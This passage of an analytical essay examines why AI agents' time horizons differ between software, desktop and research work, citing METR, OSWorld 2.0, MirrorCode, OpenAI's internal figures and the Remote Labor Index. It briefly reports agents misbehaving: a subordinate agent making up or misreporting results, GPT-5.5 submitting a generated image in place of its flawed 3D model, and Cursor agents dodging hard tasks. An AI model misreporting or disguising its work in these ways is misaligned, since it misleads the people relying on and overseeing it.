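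Wang, Wen and colleagues also found failures that had little to do with the agents. In 16 of 29 runs by the Magentic-One system, the model provider's content filter stopped the run, and the harness then printed an answer that no agent had produced. Anyone checking only final answers would have counted these runs as agents failing on long tasks.

### How memory handling affects long tasks

Some of the apparent weakness on long tasks may come from the harness, which controls how much of its earlier work an agent can access. In OSWorld 2.0, for example, a different harness might have kept the expense details that the agent forgot.

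Shortening the history an agent can see may make it worse at long tasks. When Mittal did this while keeping the number of steps the same, models' success fell more steeply with task length. A better harness would probably have to keep the right information, which is harder than keeping the context short.

Mittal also gave models every step of a task in a single prompt. The models succeeded less often overall, but their success rate fell about as steeply with task length, so working over many turns is not the only source of the difficulty.

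Better memory handling would narrow the gap only if it lengthened time horizons more on desktop tasks than on software tasks. Mittal's artificial tasks cannot show whether it would.

### How a shared weakness could produce a large gap

A general weakness on long tasks can't by itself explain why horizons differ by tens of times between domains. If agents had the same weakness everywhere, and human time measured task length equally well everywhere, their horizons would be the same in every domain. As tasks get longer, success falls at about the same slope in software and on the desktop, but it starts falling at much shorter lengths on the desktop, so desktop agents aren't unusually sensitive to longer tasks.

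The best reply is that an hour of human work can contain very different numbers of chances to fail. With a constant failure rate, the horizon in hours is roughly:

h = 0.69 / (actions per human hour × share that go wrong × share of errors never repaired)

Moderate differences in all three factors can multiply into a large gap, as in this example:

| | Software | Desktop |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per hour of human work | 50 | 200 |
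| Actions that go wrong | 1% | 2% |
| Errors the agent never repairs | 10% | 60% |
| 50% horizon | 14 hours | 17 minutes |

The resulting gap is 48-fold. Only the desktop action count is based on measurements. Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls on OSWorld 2.0 workflows, whose median human time is 1.6 hours. The other inputs are invented, so the example shows that the reply could work, but not that these are the real differences.

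The reply also fits the similar growth of desktop and software horizons since early 2025. If a better model makes half as many errors in both domains, both horizons double and their ratio stays the same. But AI developers may have improved software and desktop skills separately at similar rates, so the parallel growth is only moderate evidence for a common cause.

The explanation therefore depends on differences between domains that the failure studies do not measure. None of them counts both the errors agents make and the errors they repair on matched software and desktop tasks. The share of errors agents never repair could matter most, because agents so often ignore contrary evidence. A failed software test is hard to miss and usually helps locate the fault, whereas a wrong amount on an expense form can go unnoticed until someone in accounts rejects the claim.

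## Whether fast, checkable feedback explains the gap

A programming agent can often find out within seconds whether its work is right by running the code. One explanation for long software horizons is therefore that agents do well wherever results can be checked quickly and automatically, and badly elsewhere. This fits the rapid progress in programming and mathematics, and agents' weaker results on written work that calls for judgment. It fits desktop use less well, because horizons there are still short even though programs check most of the results in the desktop benchmarks.

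### Training and self-correction

Developers can use checkable results to train a model, and the agent can also use them to find and fix mistakes while it works.

Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of all major general-purpose models, according to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025). In this method, a model attempts a task many times, and the training software adjusts it to make the kinds of attempts that earned a reward more likely. Scoring attempts is slow, expensive and inconsistent when people have to judge them, but a developer can score millions cheaply with a program that, for instance, runs tests on code or compares an answer with a known solution.

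In 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a "verifier's rule" that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. This is a rule of thumb, not a measured relationship. By verifiable, he means that people agree on what a good answer is, answers can be checked quickly and many at a time, and the scores contain little noise and can rank answers by quality.

Self-correction needs no further training. Suppose a task consists of one-hour stages, and an agent gets each stage right 90% of the time. After each stage it runs a test, and if the test finds a mistake, it tries that stage once more. The agent's 50% time horizon then depends on how many mistakes the test catches:

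| Mistakes the test catches | Success per stage | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 7 hours |
| Half | 94.5% | 12 hours |
| Nine in ten | 98.1% | 36 hours |
| All | 99% | 69 hours |

With the same model, a perfect test makes the horizon ten times as long, while a test that misses half of the mistakes less than doubles it.

If training matters most, a model that can't run anything to check its work should still do well on the kinds of tasks it was trained on, but if self-correction matters most, it should do much worse. Marcus credits much of the recent progress to code interpreters, verification and harnesses, and less to larger models. Testing that claim would mean giving one model the same tasks with and without these tools. The available evidence mostly compares different kinds of work, so it is hard to separate the effects of training and self-correction.

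### What developers train on

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautions that progress may not have sped up on work whose results are harder to verify. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems in which models have no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on this setup. A program can score WeirdML, so if Epoch AI is right, checkable results speed up progress only when developers train on that kind of task. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

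Bengio and colleagues also found large gains where answers are easy to verify. For example, the best score on FrontierMath rose from about 10% to about 25% during 2025. But researchers have few comparable records of progress on work that needs judgment, so progress may look concentrated in checkable fields partly because it is easiest to measure there.

*How to game the METR plot*, an essay from December 2025, argues that METR's software tasks closely resemble what developers already train on. In 2025 the leading models' horizons were between one and four hours, and METR's suite had only 14 tasks of that length. Most were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering, and descriptions of them were public, so a developer could buy or generate similar tasks to train on. The essay concludes that METR measures progress in the areas where developers are trying hardest, so the trend may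 not carry over to others. It does not accuse developers of aiming at METR's chart, since they probably have other reasons to work on these skills.

In one of METR's early results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours but none of the six lasting two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. The essay suggests that Anthropic had avoided training the model on such contests because the skills can be misused. A program can easily check whether an agent has won one, so the model may have failed at checkable work because it lacked the training. Six tasks are very few, though, and an agent with a true success rate of 40% would fail all six about one time in 20.

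In the essay's comments, a METR employee replied in a personal capacity that the exponential trend does not depend on the type of curve METR fits. A co-author of the original METR paper disagreed with some of the essay but accepted that the limited number and range of tasks was a major reason for caution about time horizons.

Agents can also struggle when the goal is easy to measure. The NanoGPT speedrun's result is a single time, but The Decoder reports that METR's best agent improved it by only about 1.5%. By Wei's criteria, however, such a small gain is less verifiable than a failed software test because it is hard to distinguish from chance.

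### Judgment tasks in text

Comparisons within text-based work are the most useful here because they exclude the difficulty of seeing and operating a screen. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) covers agents that AI companies used internally. These agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify. METR's examples are reimplementing software, finding security vulnerabilities and optimisation. The agents were significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of what an adversary would do.

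This is good evidence that agents' abilities vary greatly across computer work that needs little or no screen use. It is weaker evidence that checkability explains the variation, because evading an alert opponent is also hard for other reasons.

METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues includes judgment tasks relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems and had its researchers score the designs. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

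The results for evaluation design are ambiguous. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but METR describes newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Newsroom America does not define the bar. Both statements can be true if the bar is lower than usefulness, or if the better ratings are for the models' work overall and not for any finished design. The most cautious reading is that models have improved at designing evaluations but had not yet produced one that the staff found useful.

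Newsroom America also gives no human result for this task. Designing a good evaluation is difficult, and a human researcher's first proposal might often be rejected too. Without a human comparison, the agents' result is weak evidence that they are unusually bad at judgment.

The philosophy task does have a human comparison. Scoring an argument probably takes few steps, so an agent would have little chance to forget instructions or accumulate errors. If so, the weak result suggests a problem with judgment that is separate from any general weakness on long tasks. The result also depends on whose scores METR treated as correct, since philosophers often disagree about how good an argument is.

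The same problem affects ordinary work. Lee notes that people may disagree about whether a task was done well even after it is finished. A time horizon requires a clear line between success and failure, so it is hard to calculate for the work that would best test the feedback explanation. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### OpenAI's own research tasks

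OpenAI has published success rates for the research tasks its employees give to agents. They are the most detailed figures available on real research work. OpenAI reports the following results for 2026:

| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the human times from internal measurements. Its employees gave the agents tasks from their ordinary work rather than a fixed set each month, so the mix of tasks may have changed. Success may also be hard to recognise. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

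The figures are detailed enough for a rough estimate of the time horizon. Treat every task in the two groups as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the ranges, and draw a logistic curve through the two success rates for each month:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Slope β | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizons are much less certain than the 50% horizons because they are extrapolations to tasks far shorter than any in the two groups.

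OpenAI also reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving systems, which run finished models for users. TechRadar reports that success rates from August to October were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

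Agents did far better at communication than at serving code. If fast, checkable feedback explained the gap, some of these tasks would rank in almost the opposite order. A program can test whether serving code gives the right output and how fast it runs, but no program can reliably decide whether a message to colleagues is clear and includes everything important.

Task length could account for this if communication tasks are usually shorter. Different standards could too, since a colleague may accept an adequate summary, while a serving system that occasionally crashes is a failure. The breakdown therefore gives little support to the feedback explanation, though it does not refute it.

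### Benchmark horizons and real work

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses OpenAI's figures and similar ones from Google to argue that benchmarks badly overstate how long a task AI can handle, partly because they are scored automatically. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI one.

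Some of the gap comes from whose time is counted. Naam acknowledges that METR's times are those of generally skilled programmers and that a specialist might be up to ten times faster, but he argues that a large gap would remain. When METR compared contractors with maintainers on five repairs to its own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer, so the effect of expertise could be larger than he allows, at least for small tasks.

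Naam's benchmark figures are also estimates converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, rather than METR measurements of the models in use at the two companies. The conversion assumes that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. His ratios imply 80% horizons of roughly six and nine hours, but the longest that METR had measured by May was about three hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Using three hours gives ratios of 20 for Google and 11 for OpenAI, which differences in expertise could largely explain. These ratios are likely to be too low, though, because Mythos Preview dates from the spring and newer models probably have longer horizons.

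Naam also claims that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts had predicted. In the rough estimates above, it also hardly changed between March and October. Over the same seven months, however, the 50% horizon became 2.6 times as long, doubling about every five months, compared with about every four months for software horizons on METR's suite. Naam is therefore right that OpenAI's agents didn't become much more reliable on short tasks, but they became much better at tasks lasting several hours.

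OpenAI's figures could also understate progress. If researchers give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, the success rate for a given task length will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. The figures could instead overstate progress, because researchers may avoid delegating work they expect an agent to fail at.

Even if AI agents' time horizons are much shorter on real work, a lack of checkable feedback may not be the main reason. Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones, and automatic scoring is only one of them. Another is that METR's tasks seldom require careful use of a limited resource. A real research project may differ from a benchmark in several of these ways at once.

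Comparing 50% horizons puts an upper limit on the effect of feedback. If press reports are right that GPT-6 Astra's software horizon is about 40 hours, it is about 18 times as long as the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's figures. Allowing for a 5- to 18-fold difference between newcomers and insiders leaves a factor of one to about four for everything else, including feedback. That factor would be larger if insiders have less of an advantage on long projects, which seems likely.

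Desktop horizons also look less unusual beside the 2.2-hour horizon on OpenAI's research tasks. The best desktop agents have estimated 50% horizons of half an hour to an hour, only two to four times shorter. OpenAI's human times are probably more comparable to OSWorld 2.0's than METR's are, since OSWorld 2.0 assumes people who know the software and OpenAI's figures presumably assume people who know the company's research. The standards for success may still differ a good deal, but the comparison suggests that much of the 50-fold gap may come from unusually long horizons on METR's software tasks, and less from unusually poor performance on the desktop.

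### Passing tests and doing the whole job

Automatic tests can also count work as successful when its intended users would reject it. In August 2025, METR scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, first with human-written tests and then by reviewing the work as a whole. The agent passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of its work was ready to add to the projects. Common faults included missing tests, missing documentation and poor code quality. METR estimated that even work that passed every test needed another 20 to 30 minutes, about a third of the time an experienced developer would take for the whole task.

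These results come from an early-2025 model and a small set of tasks, so they don't establish how large the difference is for current agents. Still, they show that a software horizon can depend heavily on what counts as success. If a developer rewards a model only for passing tests, the model gets no reward for writing documentation, which the tests don't check.

In OSWorld 2.0, a desktop benchmark, an agent that misses a single checkpoint fails the workflow. Typical software tests may overlook more omissions than these checkpoints do, in which case part of the gap between software and desktop horizons comes from the scoring. No study has scored both kinds of work by the same standard.

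### Why checkable desktop tasks lagged

Checkable results do not seem to be enough to produce long time horizons. Developers can use the programs that score desktop benchmarks to provide rewards in reinforcement learning, yet desktop agents have fallen far behind software agents.

Training could still explain the gap even though a program can check both software and desktop tasks, because developers could have trained on far more software tasks for the same money. Public software projects often come with tests that programmers have already written, while annotators had to create the files and scoring for each workflow in OSWorld 2.0. Practice is also slower on a desktop. In OpenComputer's comparison, graphical agents took two to four times as long per task as the command-line agent.

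If this explanation is right, desktop horizons should catch up with software horizons as developers build more practice environments. The rise in OSWorld scores since early 2025 fits that prediction, but the gap has narrowed little, if at all. Either developers still have much less training material for desktop tasks, or something else is limiting the agents.

Another possible explanation is that agents can correct their own work more easily in programming than on a desktop. A check that runs after the agent has finished can train the next model, but it can't help the current agent correct its work. A programming agent can usually write and run its own tests. On a desktop, an agent can quickly see whether a click opened the right menu, but it can rarely tell whether the amount in a form is correct.

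Researchers could test this by telling an agent after each stage of an OSWorld 2.0 workflow which checkpoints it had passed, and letting it try again. In the example with one-hour stages, a perfect check and one retry lengthened the horizon tenfold. An improvement of that size on desktop tasks would close much of the gap with software, although the software agents in METR's tests also lack a perfect check of their work.

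Giving an agent tools to inspect its work does not provide the same feedback. On OSWorld, the command-line version of GPT-5.5 could read files and run code to see what it had changed, yet it did barely better than the version that used screenshots. Most of the tasks were a few minutes long, so the benefit might be greater on longer ones. But a command can only show the agent what is in a spreadsheet, and the agent still has to work out whether that is what the user wanted.

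## Week-long projects that need no screen or body

By mid-2026, agents working entirely in text had rebuilt existing programs without help, a task that would take a person an estimated two weeks or more. They could check their work against tests as they went. Agents given six days to answer open research questions ran the experiments competently but wrote papers that experts rejected.

These projects help to separate the explanations of the gap, which make different predictions about text-only work that takes a person about 40 hours or more:

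| Explanation | Text project with a full test suite | Text project without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak perception and interface handling | Success | Success |
| General weakness on long tasks | Failure | Failure |
| Lack of fast, checkable feedback | Success | Failure |

Agents succeed here if they complete most such projects and fail if they complete few. On METR's curve, an agent with a 16-hour horizon has about a 31% chance of completing a 40-hour task, so agents with a general weakness would still complete some projects. More than one explanation can be true at once.

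### Rebuilding programs in MirrorCode

The best evidence on projects with full tests comes from MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR using 25 existing programs. The agent must write a new version of a program without seeing the source code. It can read the documentation, run the original on any input and check its own version against example tests any number of times. About a third of the tests stay hidden, so the agent cannot pass by storing the expected outputs. A program counts as solved only if the new version passes every test.

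One of the programs is gotree, a tool for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, so gotree remains unsolved by the strict standard.

That is much better than METR's software results would suggest. At a slope of 0.6, an agent with the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6, the previous model, would complete a task of this length only 3% to 16% of the time. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt gotree in several programming languages. The human time is uncertain, though, because the high end of the developers' estimate is more than eight times the low end.

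Agents still failed many of the tasks. They solved 17 of the 25 programs at least once, and on four others their best run passed over 99% of the tests. These figures count the best of many runs, so they don't measure how reliably agents succeed. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives overall solve rates of 56% for Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates would be lower for week-long projects alone, because every model reliably rebuilt the small programs.

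The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the largest programs, but Clark quotes the developers as saying that Opus 4.7 rebuilt one of them, pkl, a configuration language with 61,000 lines of code. Both accounts could be right if the developers again counted a version that failed a test or two as a success.

A commenter on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) objected that most of these programs are collections of standard functions, which an agent can write one at a time. If gotree's 40 or so commands were independent, 2 to 17 weeks of work would come to about 2 to 17 hours per command, close to the software horizons METR had already measured. But to get all 40 right half the time, an agent would need a success rate of about 98% on each. Agents have shown no such reliability on tasks of several hours in METR's suite. The most likely reason they can reach it here is that the tests show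 them which commands still fail.

Agents may also remember some of the original code, since all but a few of the programs are public. Epoch AI found that agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild others they had apparently memorised. Memory therefore doesn't explain most of the results, but it could have helped.

### A compiler, a browser and the port of Bun

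Three larger projects used many agents at once, and in each case the main account comes from someone at the company involved. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents at Anthropic wrote a compiler for the programming language C. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports on a web browser that hundreds of agents built at Cursor, which makes a code editor. The third project translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig into Rust. Jarred Sumner, a co-founder of Bun who works at Anthropic, supervised the translation.

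| Project | Agents' running time | Estimated human time | Checks | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Two weeks | No figure | Compiler test suites and GCC, an established compiler | Designed the tests and changed the harness when agents got stuck |
| Web browser | Nearly a week | Months for a team (Cursor, of such projects in general) | An AI judge after each cycle | Designed the agents' roles and instructions |
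| Bun in Rust | 11 days | A year for a small team (Sumner) | An existing test suite, the Rust compiler and AI reviewers | Monitored the work for most of the 11 days |

The C compiler project shows that agents' progress can depend heavily on how their work is checked. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could fix a different one. The agents then tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and Carlini describes this as one giant task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini in effect split the task into many short ones, each with a quick check, by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC and only a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to be in that selection, so each agent could look for a different bug.

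The finished compiler has 100,000 lines of code, cost just under $20,000 and can build a working Linux kernel. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that the compiler expert Chris Lattner was generally impressed with it. But the compiler relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produces run slowly. Carlini tried hard to fix several such limitations but did not fully succeed, because new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked. He had also given earlier models the same project. One of them, Opus 4.5, wrote a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

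At Cursor, agents that coordinated through a shared file held on to tasks for too long, and 20 of them got through only as much work as two or three. Under a looser scheme, they avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Lin had more success after dividing the agents into planners and workers, but the system still had to be restarted regularly because agents strayed from their tasks. The browser they built had over a million lines of code and some obvious faults. Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) mentions a garbled tab name and, on Google's home page, a huge plus icon near the search button. A browser test suite would probably catch such mistakes, but an AI judge can overlook them.

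The Bun rewrite had much stronger checks. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, 64 agents rewrote all 535,496 lines in about two days, and AI reviewers looked for faults in each change before the agents saved it. None of the new code compiled at first, and fixing about 1,600 compiler errors took another 12 hours. The agents could then run Bun's own tests, which make about a million checks and work whatever language Bun is written in.

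*The Rustification of Bun* includes Sumner's estimate that the rewrite would take a small team a full year. If the team had three people, that would be about 6,000 working hours. Willison (2026) quotes Sumner as saying that he spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and having Claude correct the process. At ten hours a day, that would be up to 110 hours of an expert's work. The port is therefore strong evidence that agents can multiply what one engineer produces, but weaker evidence about what they can finish alone.

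The result also works outside the tests. In July, Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Anthropic's widely used Claude Code program and concluded that the new version of Bun was already running on millions of devices.

None of these projects provides a success rate. At the 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, and three successes in three attempts are compatible with a rate as low as 37%. Companies also choose which projects to write about, and they are probably less likely to write about failures. Anthropic reports that individual developers migrated ten code packages, each with tens to hundreds of thousands of lines, within a month. This makes it less likely that Bun was a fluke, but the count leaves out any migrations that developers abandoned.

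### Research questions without a test suite

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it was built for. The agents could not look up the answers, and the researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results as they would a conference submission.

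Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model and further credits for experiments. The researchers intervened three times: to repair a fault in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The researchers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering without help, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty rented machines. Five times, a subordinate agent made up or misreported a result, and the main agent caught it each time. The researchers also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own.

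The agents went wrong in choosing what to pursue. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on data changes rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then argued that no good detector could exist and spent the rest of the project supporting that conclusion. One author called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

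AI reviewers criticized successive drafts of the agents' work, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. Its comments included many of the faults that the authors later found, but it listed the fatal ones alongside minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They had no equivalent of a software test to show whether a new research direction would be better than the old one.

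Some failures look more like a general weakness on long tasks. The agents acknowledged rules about how long to spend exploring and later ignored them, and both papers ran over the page limit. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw most of the same problems. This agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

The study covered only two projects, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the study's lead researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team released the reviews and many of the records so that others could check its interpretation.

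The length of the projects makes the result harder to interpret. The original papers took months of work, although the agents had to answer only one question from each. Suppose a person would need six weeks, or 240 working hours, for each question. An agent with a 40-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 would succeed about 17% of the time and would fail both projects about two times in three. The rejections alone therefore don't show that the lack of a test suite caused the failures. The comparison with gotree is stronger evidence, because agents rebuilt that program almost perfectly although it may take a person just as long.

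### Freelance projects with images, sound and design files

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on a broader range of work. Its 240 projects, most of them from freelancers, cover fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The freelancers reported spending a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9 hours per project. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

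The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8% in the ranking of 10 November. Some of the rise since 2025 comes from better conditions. The earlier agents could spend at most $30 per project, while Fable 5 could spend $150 and had a second agent criticising its work.

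Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* breaks down the failures. The figures describe agents from 2025, and they add up to more than 100% because a project can fail in several ways:

| Problem | Share of failed projects | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Amateurish drawings or 3D models |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video that stops early, or missing files |
| Faulty files | 17.6% | Empty or corrupt files |
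| Inconsistency | 14.8% | A house that changes shape between views |

Missing files and inconsistent views are what you would expect if an agent loses track of a long project. Poor quality has more possible causes, including weak perception. The Center for AI Safety thinks today's agents are still weakest at operating professional software and judging the result as a client would. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a convincing picture of a bathroom and submitted it, although its actual 3D model was misshapen.

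An AI judge has the same weakness. The Center for AI Safety built one and calibrated it on older models, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. Agents and developers therefore have no cheap, accurate way to check much of this work. The score has still risen quickly, which is evidence against the view that agents make little progress without automatic checks.

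Programming projects often go wrong too, according to Welingelichte Kringen, so perception isn't the only problem. However, these projects may not resemble the software tasks in METR's suite. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end development, the part of programming users never see, because their evaluators could not easily judge it.

In July, agents were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken the freelancer longer, and if anything slightly more likely. An agent can fail to transcribe music that a professional could transcribe quickly, but finish some illustration or coding in minutes that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety therefore decided against calculating a time horizon. If success was still unrelated to length in November, Fable 5.2 would complete about 40% of the week-long projects too. Such projects are still easier to hand over than most jobs. *What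 do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained.

### Which predictions hold up

Weak perception cannot be the only obstacle to week-long projects. The research agents did nearly all of their work through text and code, and the graders' main criticisms were of their choice of data, their reasoning and their writing. Weak perception is still a plausible cause of many failures in design and video work.

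Of the three explanations, only the lack of checkable feedback correctly predicts both the rebuilt programs and the rejected papers. But the projects also differ in how much the agent must decide. An agent that rebuilds gotree is told what to build, whereas much of the work in research is choosing a promising direction. A fairer test would be to run MirrorCode again with only the documentation, removing the example tests and the working original. If agents then failed at programs they can now rebuild, the checks would explain most of their current success, although some failures might occur because the documentation alone leaves some of the required behaviour unclear.

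Agents can succeed at some projects of this length, but they still have the weakness that led to the prediction that they would fail at all of them. Carlini's agents started each session with no memory of earlier work and relied on progress notes and failing tests to find out what remained to be done. Tests can therefore partly make up for an agent's forgetfulness as well as catch its mistakes. The research agents also kept a log, but they could not learn from it that the project was still on the wrong track, as they could have from a failing test.
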